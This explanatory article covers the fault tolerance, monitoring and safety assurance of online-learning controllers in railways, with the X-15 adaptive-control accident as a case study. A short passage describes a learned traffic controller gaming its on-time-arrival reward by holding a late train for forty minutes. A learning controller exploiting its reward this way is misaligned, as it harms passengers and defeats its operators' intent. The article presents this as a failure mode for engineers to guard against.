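# Fault tolerance and performance monitoring for AI controllers that learn online in railways and other safety-critical networks

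## What is an online-learning controller, and what already keeps a railway safe?

A controller is the component that turns measurements into commands. On a railway, one controller may use a train's speed and position to set its traction and braking, while another uses the positions of twenty trains to decide the order in which they pass through a junction. Most controllers behave the same way from day to day because engineers fixed their rules before release. An online-learning controller updates itself from data it receives in service. It is then no longer quite the controller that was tested before release, and each update can widen the difference. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep giving acceptable service when part of it goes wrong, and it is harder to show for a part that keeps changing.

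Today's driverless metros follow coded rules and a schedule and do not learn from experience (Bešinović, De Donato and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in Railway Transport*), so they are not examples of online learning. Engineers at the train maker Alstom report that railways so far use artificial intelligence only where safety does not depend on it, and they attribute this to strict standards and regulations (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*).

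### Frozen, retrained, or learning in service

Take a metro train that must stop with its doors opposite the platform doors. Its controller starts braking at a distance *d* before the stopping mark. After each stop it measures the error *e*, in metres past the mark (negative if the train stopped short), and sets the next distance:

*d*(next) = *d* + *a* × *e*

Here *a* is the learning rate. If it is 0.25, a train that overruns by 2 metres starts braking half a metre earlier next time. A real controller would adjust a whole braking curve, but one number is enough to show the three cases that writers often fail to distinguish.

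With a **frozen model**, engineers estimate *d* from test runs and hold it constant. If the brake pads wear, the train overruns a little every day until someone releases a new version.

With **periodic offline retraining**, engineers collect data from some months of stops, work out a new *d* away from the train, test it and release it as version 2. The model does not change between releases. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) covers this case. MLOps is the routine of developing, releasing and monitoring machine-learning software. Railways have traditionally tested and validated safety software at the design stage, and the paper proposes repeating verification and safety assessment as the learned parts develop. It is part of safe.trAIn, a project on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train.

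With **online learning**, the formula runs on the train itself, and each change it makes is called a learned update. A train that makes 300 stops in a day goes through 300 learned updates, and by evening it is using a value that nobody has tested.

Online learning is attractive because it can respond quickly to drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that makes earlier learning less valid. Even wet leaves on the track in October can cause drift. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider drift feasible to detect but difficult to respond to. A retrained model may also need a revised operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work, and they call that change process costly and long. An online learner avoids the wait by skipping the checks that cause it. *Using Machine Learning to Enhance Vehicles Traffic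 in ATN (PRT) Systems* (2017), a paper on networks of small automatic cabins, had already suggested that control could learn during everyday operation, adapting to the number of vehicles, passenger demand, track faults and weather.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

The braking formula corrects one number using one measured error. Much research on train driving uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a score for each. The *state* is the information the program has at a given moment, such as speed, distance to the next station and time left in the timetable. The *action* is its command, such as a level of traction or braking. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, for example a penalty for energy used and for seconds of delay. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to raise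 the expected total of future rewards, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program has to try some actions with unknown results to find out which ones raise this total.

*Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two algorithms of this kind that used less energy on a subway than expert drivers and existing automatic driving did. Researchers usually develop such methods in virtual environments, where trial and error is harmless. On a real line, a wrong action can take the train over the speed limit, the risk that motivated *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023). Reinforcement learning is different from online learning, though, because a policy can learn in a simulator and then go into service unchanged, as a frozen model.

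### The layers of railway control

An online-learning controller would be added to a railway system that already has several layers, each with its own function. The time scales below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary between railways.

| Layer | What it decides | How fast | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | Whether a route over the points is free of conflict; locks it before a signal clears | Seconds to set a route, minutes to hold it | Yes |
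| Automatic train protection (ATP) | Whether the train is within its speed and stopping limits; brakes if it is not | Fractions of a second, repeatedly | Yes |
| Automatic train operation (ATO) | Traction, coasting, braking, where to stop, sometimes doors | Fractions of a second for commands, minutes for the speed plan | None with a driver in the cab; in dispute without one |
| Traffic management | Order and timing of trains, which routes to request | Tens of seconds to minutes | Leaves the final check to the interlocking |

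The standard ATP in Europe is the European Train Control System (ETCS). It gives each train a movement authority, the stretch of line it may use, and checks whether the train can still stop before that stretch ends. A train at speed *v* with guaranteed deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 242 metres at 22 metres per second. When the distance left, less a margin, falls to the stopping distance, ETCS applies the brakes regardless of ATO's commands.

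The grade of automation (GoA) determines how much of the work ATO does, and *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets this out task by task. In GoA1, a driver operates the train under ATP. In GoA2, ATO drives, and a driver in the cab watches the track and handles emergencies. In GoA3, an attendant elsewhere on the train replaces the driver, and GoA4 needs no staff on board.

The ERTMS Users Group, the railways' association for the European system, states that ATO "is not a safety critical system". Its *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) allows ATO to drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and assigns any safety requirement found in ATO to another system. The members agreed to that text only for GoA1 and GoA2.

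### What a bad learner can and cannot do

Suppose the braking controller has learned badly and starts to brake 50 metres too late. ATP applies the brakes when the remaining distance reaches the limit. The train stops hard, probably in the wrong place, and the service loses some minutes. Or suppose the learner works in traffic management and sends a slow freight train ahead of an express, which then has to wait. If the learner requests two routes that cross, the interlocking refuses the second until the first is clear. In each case the learner's mistake delays trains, but a collision between trains would need a second failure in a layer the learner does not control.

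This argument is sound, but it depends on several things being true of the layers below.

One is their data. The signalling suppliers' consortium UNISIG defines the central hazard of ETCS as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS", so the definition depends on the information ETCS receives. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) assumes that the trackside sends correct information, and describes overall safety as "critically dependent" on the train data that staff enter. If a railway let a learned estimate of braking power feed the ATP calculation, ATP would depend on the learner it is meant to contain.

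Another is the brakes, which lie outside ETCS and which it can only command. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025), a study for the European rail research programme, leaves open whether existing brake monitoring would help if ATO had overheated the pads by braking constantly down a long slope with a heavy train. An online-learning controller could plausibly learn to brake this way, since long, gentle braking gives a smooth ride. It would then have weakened the brakes that ATP relies on without sending ATP any false message.

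Some ATP systems check a train only at fixed points instead of continuously. *Intermittent and Continous ATP* explains that railways accepted equipment of this kind that is not fail-safe because the driver and the train stop are independent and unlikely to fail at the same time. If a learning controller replaces the driver, someone has to make that argument again for the controller.

ATP also does not detect obstacles. In Taichung in 2023, a construction crane fell onto the metro track, and a stationary driverless train then set off and hit it. The layers themselves can also fail. During tests of new signalling in Hong Kong in 2019, a programming error made the ATP malfunction and two trains collided at a crossover. In Osaka in 1993, an automated train ran past its terminus into a buffer stop, injuring 217 people. Investigators believed that relays in the ATO equipment had failed to pass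 on the brake command, so a fault in the "non-safety" layer can injure people if no layer beneath it catches the fault.

### Faults, errors and failures

In engineering, a *fault* is a defect, an *error* is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a *failure* occurs when the system no longer delivers the service it should. For example, entering too small a wheel diameter is a fault, and the resulting computed speed, which is too low, is an error. If the train then runs past its stopping point, the system has failed. A fault can exist for years before it causes an error. Fault tolerance means preventing faults from leading to failures.

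Learning can introduce a fault into a controller even when every line of its program is correct. For example, the braking controller learns a bad value of *d* after a hundred stops on wet rail, or when its position sensor reads two metres short.

A *fail-safe* design responds to a failure by entering a state that causes no harm, which on a railway usually means stopping the train. A *fail-operational* design keeps the function going, perhaps at a reduced level. Aircraft need fail-operational designs because they cannot stop in mid-air. Railways have mostly been able to rely on fail-safe designs, with exceptions. Foreste and Viacava discuss the passenger alarm, which today brakes the train if the driver does not respond within ten seconds. They warn that on a driverless train, the same automatic braking might be dangerous in a tunnel or with a fire on board. A burning train has to keep running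 until it reaches a place where people can get out, so its traction control then matters for safety.

### Redundancy and voting

The usual way to survive a hardware fault is to install duplicate hardware. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, three computers receive the same inputs and calculate the same output, and a voter passes on any result that at least two agree on. If one computer breaks, the other two outvote it and the train keeps moving. The system still compares the remaining two, and if they disagree, it goes to its safe state.

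Suppose each computer has a probability *p* of giving a wrong output in a given hour, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if two or three fail together, with a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3*p*². For *p* = 1 in 10,000 that is 3 in 100 million. (The figure is pessimistic, since it assumes that two faulty computers produce the same wrong answer.)

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Three copies of one program contain the same design faults and meet them on the same input, so they can all give the same wrong answer and the voter detects no disagreement. If 1 per cent of failures strike all three copies at once, they add 1 in a million to the total, over thirty times the figure for independent failures. A fourth copy would not help, because it would contain the same faults. Having different teams write separate programs for the same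 task helps to the extent that they do not make the same mistakes.

Online learning makes this worse, and voting cannot fix it. If the three copies learn from the same data, they all acquire the same bad update, but if they learn from different data, they grow apart and the voter starts to detect disagreements when nothing has failed.

### Safety integrity levels

Whether a function needs this much protection depends on what its failure could do. Railways assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how dependable it must be. Each level has a band of tolerable hazard rates, the dangerous failures per hour that a railway may accept from one function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the four bands, and Foreste and Viacava add the class below SIL 1. The right-hand column is a simple conversion of these rates.

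| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more | 11 years or less |

UNISIG requires a SIL 4 process for ETCS, the highest safety integrity level, and limits the central ETCS hazard to a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the equipment on the train and 10⁻⁹ per hour for the trackside equipment. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that on the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3. Intermittent train stops are usually rated SIL 2 in the literature.

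Learned models are far from meeting such figures. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say the typical target for such models is 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time and gives one output a second is wrong 36 times an hour. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, so this rate is not directly comparable with one failure in a hundred million hours, but it is not obvious that better training data will close a gap this large.

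The claim that ATO carries no safety duty does not hold for all of its functions. Foreste and Viacava assessed each function of ATO for driverless trains. They set a tolerable hazard rate based on the worst credible accident (10⁻⁹ per hour if many people could die, 10⁻⁷ if at least one could), then relaxed it wherever a barrier independent of ATO would reduce the risk. Stopping exactly at the intended place fell in the lowest class, with a tolerable rate above 10⁻⁴. Keeping to the timetable and saving energy were assigned 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1), regulating traction and braking effort 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2), and starting the door-opening sequence 10⁻⁹ (SIL 4). The braking learner in the earlier example is therefore nearly harmless if it can only shift the stopping point, but it affects safety if it can set the braking effort. The designers had assumed Basic Integrity for the whole driving module, but the safety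 team could not confirm it. The team's proposed remedies included further independent barriers and a safety-rated module to supervise the hazardous outputs.

A railway claims a SIL in a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence comes from the version that engineers assessed, and a learned update changes that version. The safety case can still rely on four measures that designers put around the learner. A performance monitor tracks the controller's measured behaviour over time and raises an alarm when that behaviour worsens. A safety filter independently checks each command and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. A fallback, which may be a simpler controller, a procedure or a person, takes over when the learner is switched off. Rollback returns the controller to an earlier version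 that the railway had accepted.

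## Why does a controller that changes in service need watching?

The clearest evidence in a safety case is a long record of running without a dangerous failure. Simple arithmetic shows how much of that evidence is lost when the controller changes.

### How much a clean record proves

If a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without such a failure is e^(−λ*n*). When a fleet has recorded no dangerous failures in *n* hours, engineers can reject any rate that would have given that record less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* ≈ 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

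A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year logs 5 million hours a year in total, or about 13,700 a day.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 22 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million | 6 years |
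| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 60 years |

A single failure during that time would raise the requirement from 60 years to about 95. Relying only on failure counts is therefore impractical at SIL 4, even for a controller that never changes. This is one reason UNISIG asks for a strict development process as well as a low hazard rate.

If the controller changes every night, each version runs for only one day. A day without a failure across the whole fleet supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 20,000 times the SIL 4 limit. If each train learns from its own stops, each version runs on one train for about 14 hours, and the bound is roughly one failure every five hours.

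A day without failures is also weak evidence that the latest update is safe. If last night's update had raised the true failure rate to 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the SIL 4 limit, the fleet would still have an 87 per cent chance of finishing the day without a failure. Engineers who wait for failures will usually learn about a bad update long after a newer one has replaced it.

The table shows that functions with little bearing on safety need less time to gather evidence. Foreste and Viacava tolerate a rate above 10⁻⁴ per hour for exact stopping, so if the stopping point were updated across the fleet once a week, there could be enough evidence for each version before the next update. They tolerate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for traction and braking effort, and gathering the evidence for each version would take six years.

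All these figures rest on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, someone notices every failure, and the recorded hours resemble future hours. The last assumption is the weakest on a railway, since a million hours of operation in July are little evidence of how a controller will perform in November. Engineers also have to know which version of the controller was running at any given time. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, recommends configuration control over data and algorithms as well as hardware and software. If 1,000 trains each learn separately every night, engineers have to track 365,000 versions a year.

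### Does evidence carry over between versions?

If last night's update changed the controller only slightly, most of the earlier evidence should still apply, and the count need not restart at zero. Whether this is true depends on which measure of the change is small.

Suppose the controller that stops a metro train opposite the platform doors makes stopping errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of half a metre, and that an overrun of 3 metres or more is dangerous because of a buffer stop. If the average stop is on the mark, about one stop in a billion overruns by that much. With 1,000 trains each making 300 stops a day, that is one dangerous overrun in about nine years.

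An update that moves the average stop forward by only 10 centimetres more than triples the probability of a dangerous overrun. After five nights of such updates in the same direction, the probability is one in 3.5 million stops. After ten nights it is one in 32,000, or nine or ten dangerous overruns a day. The exact numbers are unreliable because real stopping errors may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. But rare failures generally come from the edge of a distribution, where a small shift can have a large effect, and shifts can add up over many nights even if each night's shift is limited.

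It works better to limit the total change from the assessed version. If a fixed program keeps the braking distance within half a metre of the tested value, engineers can assess the worst value in that range once, and the result covers every update inside it. This is easy with a single parameter, but a neural network has thousands or more, and their effects combine, so nobody can test all the combinations.

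Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, takes a similar view. It requires a demonstration that every possible change in a continuously learning system's behaviour is safe, calls this "likely to be infeasible in most cases", and is mostly limited to systems trained before deployment. A learner like the stopping controller, which has few parameters and hard limits on them, could be an exception.

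### How learning goes wrong

An update can make a controller worse even when all the equipment is working. One cause is that new data overwrites what the controller learned earlier. In the braking formula with a learning rate of 0.25, the value from ten stops ago retains less than 6 per cent of its influence. After a dry summer, effectively nothing remains of what the controller learned about slippery rails last autumn. On the first morning of leaf fall, the train approaches at 20 metres per second and starts braking 200 metres out, as it did the day before. If crushed leaves cut the deceleration from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 250 metres and overruns by 50. ATP may intervene before that, but the slippery rail limits its braking too.

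More complex models forget as well, because they use the same internal numbers for every condition. *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (Lourenço, Osório and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in trackside equipment that detects damaged wheels. A model that trains on one task and then on another quickly forgets the first, but the same model retains both if the examples are mixed, so the forgetting comes from the order of training and not from the model's capacity. The paper's remedy is replay, which means storing old examples and mixing them with the new ones. For the braking controller, this would mean keeping data from last November's stops and still training on it in July, which would make the controller adapt more slowly to July's conditions.

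A controller also influences the data it learns from. Suppose a traffic-management learner has estimated, from a few bad days during track repairs, that letting a freight train through a junction first delays the express behind it by six minutes. Holding the freight train causes a delay of only two minutes, so the learner always holds it. After the repairs end, letting the freight train through first would cause a delay of only one minute, but the learner never does so and therefore never collects the data that would correct its estimate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk learning systems to reduce the risk of such feedback loops.

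Exploration, the deliberate trial of actions with uncertain results, would break the loop. At the junction it causes an occasional delay, but in a train's traction control the consequences could be worse. A learner that issues one command a second and picks 1 per cent of them at random makes 36 trial commands an hour, or about half a million a day across the fleet. Most would pass unnoticed, but one might be full traction just before a platform. Designers can restrict the trials to actions known to be safe, but only if someone has identified those actions.

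Faulty sensors do more lasting damage to a controller that learns than to one that follows a fixed rule. If the sensor that measures the stopping position reads 2 metres short, a perfect stop registers as 2 metres too early. The controller brakes a little later each time until the train stops 2 metres too far along. By then the recorded error is zero, so the performance logs look excellent. After a technician replaces the sensor, the controller still has the bad setting and needs eleven more stops to bring the error below 10 centimetres, whereas a braking point fixed in advance by engineers would not have moved.

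Sometimes the learner does what its reward specifies, but the reward is wrong. Suppose a railway scores its traffic controller by the number of trains that arrive within five minutes of schedule. Delaying a train that is already six minutes late does not lower the score, so the controller can improve its score by holding that train for forty minutes to keep two others just under the limit. A frozen controller can have the same defect, but testers have a chance to find it before release, whereas an online learner may start exploiting it after a year of running well.

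Controllers that learn can also disrupt one another. For example, three junctions on the way to a terminus might each have a controller that learns how early to release trains. If trains arrive 40 seconds late and each controller corrects three quarters of the lateness, one controller alone would cut it to 10 seconds. All three together make the next trains 90 seconds earlier, so they arrive 50 seconds early. The ones after that arrive about 62 seconds late, and the swings keep growing. Each controller would pass a test on its own, but in service its data keep changing because the other two are learning.

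### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, a self-adjusting controller contributed to the death of Major Michael Adams, a test pilot flying an X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft. *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (Jenkins, 2000) records his death as the only one in the X-15 programme. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

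The X-15 flew from dense air almost into a vacuum and back, usually within about 12 minutes. In thin air, a control surface has to move a long way to turn the aircraft, but the same movement in dense air would turn it violently. The *gain* is the factor that converts an error in the aircraft's rotation into movement of the control surfaces. Pilots selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, a controller that set its own gains. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the system was on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The MH-96 was much simpler than a neural network and did not retain what it learned, but it did change its own parameters in flight based on the data it received.

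The X-15's adaptive controller was vulnerable because it estimated stability from one signal, a small oscillation. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how other events could disturb that signal. Turbulence, electrical noise or movements of the pilot's stick often drove the gain too low. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose beyond its stable limit. The control surfaces then swung as fast as their actuators could move them, in an oscillation that sustained itself. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll and the pitch commands had used all their movement.

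Before the accident, X-15-3 had flown 64 times without being lost. Applied to flights instead of hours, the 3/*n* rule excludes only loss rates above about one in 21 flights.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the 65th flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the commercial motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. According to NASA (2015), the experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude. Adams reported warning lights, then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft was slowly turning away from its direction of flight, but ground control told him he was looking "real good". Just under four minutes after release, he reported a spin.

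The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate and swung the control surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

NASA's accounts agree that the electrical disturbance started the sequence and that the MH-96 failed at the end, when the aircraft had left the spin but still had to pull out of its dive. They differ slightly on what caused the break-up. NASA's 1971 report attributes it to the loss of damping and control, which let the aircraft's motions continue until the forces were too great. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive forces to the oscillating surfaces.

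How much the MH-96 contributed to the spin is harder to settle. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in 2008 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96's gains could not compensate, and the simulated aircraft went into a spin. A modern adaptive controller withstood the same failure, and the paper claims that it would have flown all of the X-15's missions, about 200, safely. That is a large claim to base on an assumed 80 per cent loss, and the simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings before the spin or the recovery after it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives more weight to the combined electrical, control and instrument failures and their effect on the pilot's decisions.

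The accident board and others speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and they point instead to his workload and an instrument with two display modes. They also make two judgements that are plausible but cannot be tested. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that the final oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

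The crash should concern railways because its contributing causes were ordinary. Engineers knew about the oscillation and considered it harmless within its own subsystem, and the electrical fault came from equipment that nobody considered flight-critical. A thorough test of the MH-96 alone would not have combined the two. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, warned in the agency's 2015 article that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation, which older mathematical methods can predict.

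### What happens to a frozen controller

Freezing the controller removes these mechanisms, but the railway keeps changing. Suppose worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance by 5 centimetres a day. After two months, a train with a frozen braking point stops 3 metres past the mark. If engineers retrain the controller offline every month, the error stays below about 1.5 metres, and if the controller learns at every stop, the error stays close to zero. Such overshoots are mostly a nuisance until the train passes the end of the platform. A frozen controller can also become dangerous, for example if its braking commands were tuned for lighter trains than the railway now runs. The 60 years of evidence in the table have the same problem, since no railway keeps its track, trains and traffic constant for that long.

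Lourenço and colleagues argue that training a fault detector only once assumes that the training data cover every type of fault, whereas real equipment goes through upgrades, new faults and changes of speed and load. Retraining from scratch takes time and a great deal of storage. Adelard has doubts about assurance but accepts that continuous learning is particularly useful where the input data change slowly over time.

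The X-15 programme allowed a rare comparison of adaptive and fixed control on the same type of aircraft. Pilots rated the two about equally in most phases of flight. The adaptive system was better in thin air and during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest, because it damped the aircraft's swings before the forces built up. In its 1971 report, NASA judged X-15-3, which had the adaptive system, superior to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. Adaptation helped where one fixed setting could not suit all conditions and added little elsewhere. NASA later designed the control system of its Space Launch System rocket as a fixed controller with an adaptive part added.

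The same programme shows a less obvious problem, which is that adaptation can hide faults. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for the failures. A learning brake controller would compensate for worn pads by braking earlier. The train would still stop in the right place, without the overruns that would reveal the wear under a frozen controller and might send the train to the workshop. A railway that lets the controller learn should therefore record the braking distance as well as the stopping error.

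A frozen controller can still respond to changing conditions. Engineers can give it a measurement of rail moisture or train weight and a fixed rule for using it, then test the rule over the whole range before release. Where a sensor can measure the changing condition, this provides much of the expected benefit of online learning without changing the controller. Where the change is slow, offline retraining can keep up, despite the cost of reapproval. The case for online learning is therefore strongest where conditions change faster than engineers can release new versions, no sensor measures the cause directly, and a mistake would cause short delays rather than deaths. Choosing the order of trains at a busy junction may meet these conditions, as long as the interlocking still checks every route. On present evidence, controlling the braking effort of a driverless train does not meet them.

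Frozen controllers and those that learn online both need watching, but online learners need faster checks. For a frozen controller, drift detectors, which compare recent data with older data, may have weeks to detect that conditions on the railway have changed since the original tests. An online learner that makes 300 updates a day can go wrong within a few hours.

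## Where have controllers been allowed to learn in service?

Few controllers in safety-critical networks have learned in service. The best candidate for one in railways is a program that stops subway trains at platforms, and the clearest example in any field is the controller on a NASA test aircraft. Most other systems that researchers call adaptive or self-learning changed their parameters only in a simulator.

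Classifying a system requires knowing whether its parameters kept changing after release, and whether it ran in simulation, on trial or in daily operation. Neither can be determined from the words "online" and "adaptive", because researchers also use them for programs that react to new measurements while their parameters stay fixed.

### Stopping trains at platforms

On metro lines with platform screen doors, a train has to stop within a few tens of centimetres of its mark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning Algorithms for Train Automatic Stop Control Using Precise Location Data*, proposed online learning for this task. They argued that existing methods made unpredictable stopping errors and wore the brakes quickly. Their approach relies on balises, which are transponders on the track that give a passing train its exact position.

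*Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* (2017) describes one such algorithm, the heuristic online learning algorithm (HOA), which adjusts the deceleration each time the train passes a balise on its way into the station.

A simplified example shows why this helps. A train at speed *v* with a distance *s* left must decelerate at *v*²/(2*s*) to stop on the mark. Suppose it passes a balise 50 metres before the mark at 10 metres per second. It must decelerate at 1 metre per second squared, but its worn brakes deliver only 90 per cent of what the controller commands. Without correction, the train stops 5.6 metres past the mark. If the controller recalculates at two more balises, 20 and 5 metres before the mark, the overrun shrinks to 56 centimetres, because only the shortfall over the last 5 metres goes uncorrected.

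So far the controller has only reacted to its position. It starts to learn when it compares the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it got, estimates that the brakes are at 90 per cent, and commands more to compensate. It could then stop on the mark. Discarding the estimate at every station is safer than keeping it, because a bad estimate can then spoil only one stop, whereas errors in a retained estimate can build up over many stops. The adjustments described for HOA take place within a single stop, so they carry less risk.

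*Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* also reports that an operational subway had used HOA successfully for several years. If that is right, HOA is a rare example of a railway controller that learned in daily passenger service. But the claim is second-hand. The paper is about security, and it tests HOA only in simulations, using a braking model fitted to data from a working subway. The claim also leaves open how often HOA stopped trains badly and whether anyone compared it with a fixed controller on the same line.

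The security problem applies to any controller that learns from balises. An attacker who alters a balise's message can shift the reported position by some metres. The train then stops in the wrong place, as it would with a faulty position sensor, and a controller that keeps its estimates may continue to stop trains in the wrong place after the attack has ended.

Published stopping errors come mostly from simulation. *Developing Train Station Parking Algorithms* compares three methods that also use balises, each choosing among five braking rates. Two use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. In simulations based on real data, all three stopped the train within 30 centimetres of the mark, the paper's stated requirement for urban rail. The 56-centimetre overrun in the example would fail that requirement.

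Tests on real trains are much rarer. *Precise Stop Control and Experimental Validation for Metro Train* (2022) reports one, in which a new stopping controller outperformed the train's existing system. The paper notes that few studies include such a test because researchers have extremely limited access to trains. The new controller uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities such as speed and position from noisy measurements, so the trial is not evidence about controllers that learn on real trains.

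### Driving between stations

Freight railways already use the mildest form of online learning, which is estimating a few physical quantities during the journey. Energy-management systems such as Wabtec's Trip Optimizer calculate a fuel-saving speed plan and refine their estimates of the train's characteristics as it runs. Suppose the paperwork gives a train's weight as 5,000 tonnes. A net force of 250 kilonewtons should then accelerate it at 0.05 metres per second squared. If it accelerates at only 0.045, it probably weighs about 5,560 tonnes, and the system should plan to brake earlier.

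This counts as online learning, but the number that changes has a physical meaning, which makes it easy to limit. A program can reject any estimate below the mass of the empty wagons or above what the locomotives could pull. A typical weight in a neural network has no physical meaning on its own, so engineers have no such limits for it.

Researchers at Sophia University in Tokyo have developed a neural-network driving controller for trains, described in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Railway Speed Control* (Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake, *IEEE Access*, March 2026). According to the university's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026), the controller can learn from past driving patterns and adapt to changing railway conditions over time. All the tests took place in simulation, so they don't show it learning in service.

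The controller uses recurrent soft actor-critic. Actor-critic methods train two networks together, an actor that chooses commands and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The "soft" version also rewards the actor for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring during training. "Recurrent" means that the network retains information about earlier moments. This helps because traction and brakes respond with a delay, so a train's present speed and position do not fully determine what it will do next. For example, two trains may pass the same spot at 60 km/h, but one will soon slow down because it has just received a braking command that has not yet taken effect.

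This kind of memory differs from online learning, though the two are easily confused. A recurrent network's parameters can stay fixed while the information it holds changes from moment to moment. A network with frozen parameters could detect that a train is accelerating sluggishly, adjust how it drives that train, and then reset for the next one. Engineers could still test the network before release, but they would have to test it on sequences of events, not just single moments.

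The Sophia controller first learned from examples of expert driving and then by trial and error. Lyu and Miyatake tested it on simulated runs of about two kilometres between stations, with gradients, changing speed limits and required arrival times. A safety filter overrode commands that would have broken a speed limit or left too little room to brake. The controller learned faster and performed better than four widely used reinforcement learning methods, including soft actor-critic without the memory. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum, which dynamic programming can calculate under ideal conditions. The announcement gives no figures for energy or timekeeping, so the size of these advantages is hard to judge.

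Moving from the simulator to the track remains the hard step. According to *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, a major obstacle is that reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety either while it learns or when it applies what it has learned. Freezing the policy before release removes the risk of learning in service, but the frozen policy may still act unsafely.

### Rescheduling trains in Flatland

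Traffic management seems a more promising place for online learning, since the interlocking still checks every route, but research there has not reached live railways either. Much of it uses Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move across a grid of cells and compete for the same track. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) used Flatland to develop Maze-Flatland, which reschedules trains after breakdowns. Some of the team work for SBB, the Swiss Federal Railways.

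Their design addresses a problem with how earlier learners gained experience. In Flatland, a train chooses at each step whether to go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or carry on as before. A train enters the network by choosing "forward", the same action it uses to move along the track. Castagna and colleagues found that fewer than 15 per cent of forward actions were departures. A single policy therefore gets plenty of practice at moving trains but little at deciding when to release them, although releasing too many can jam the whole network. The two tasks also conflict, since holding a train back looks bad for that train even when it helps the others.

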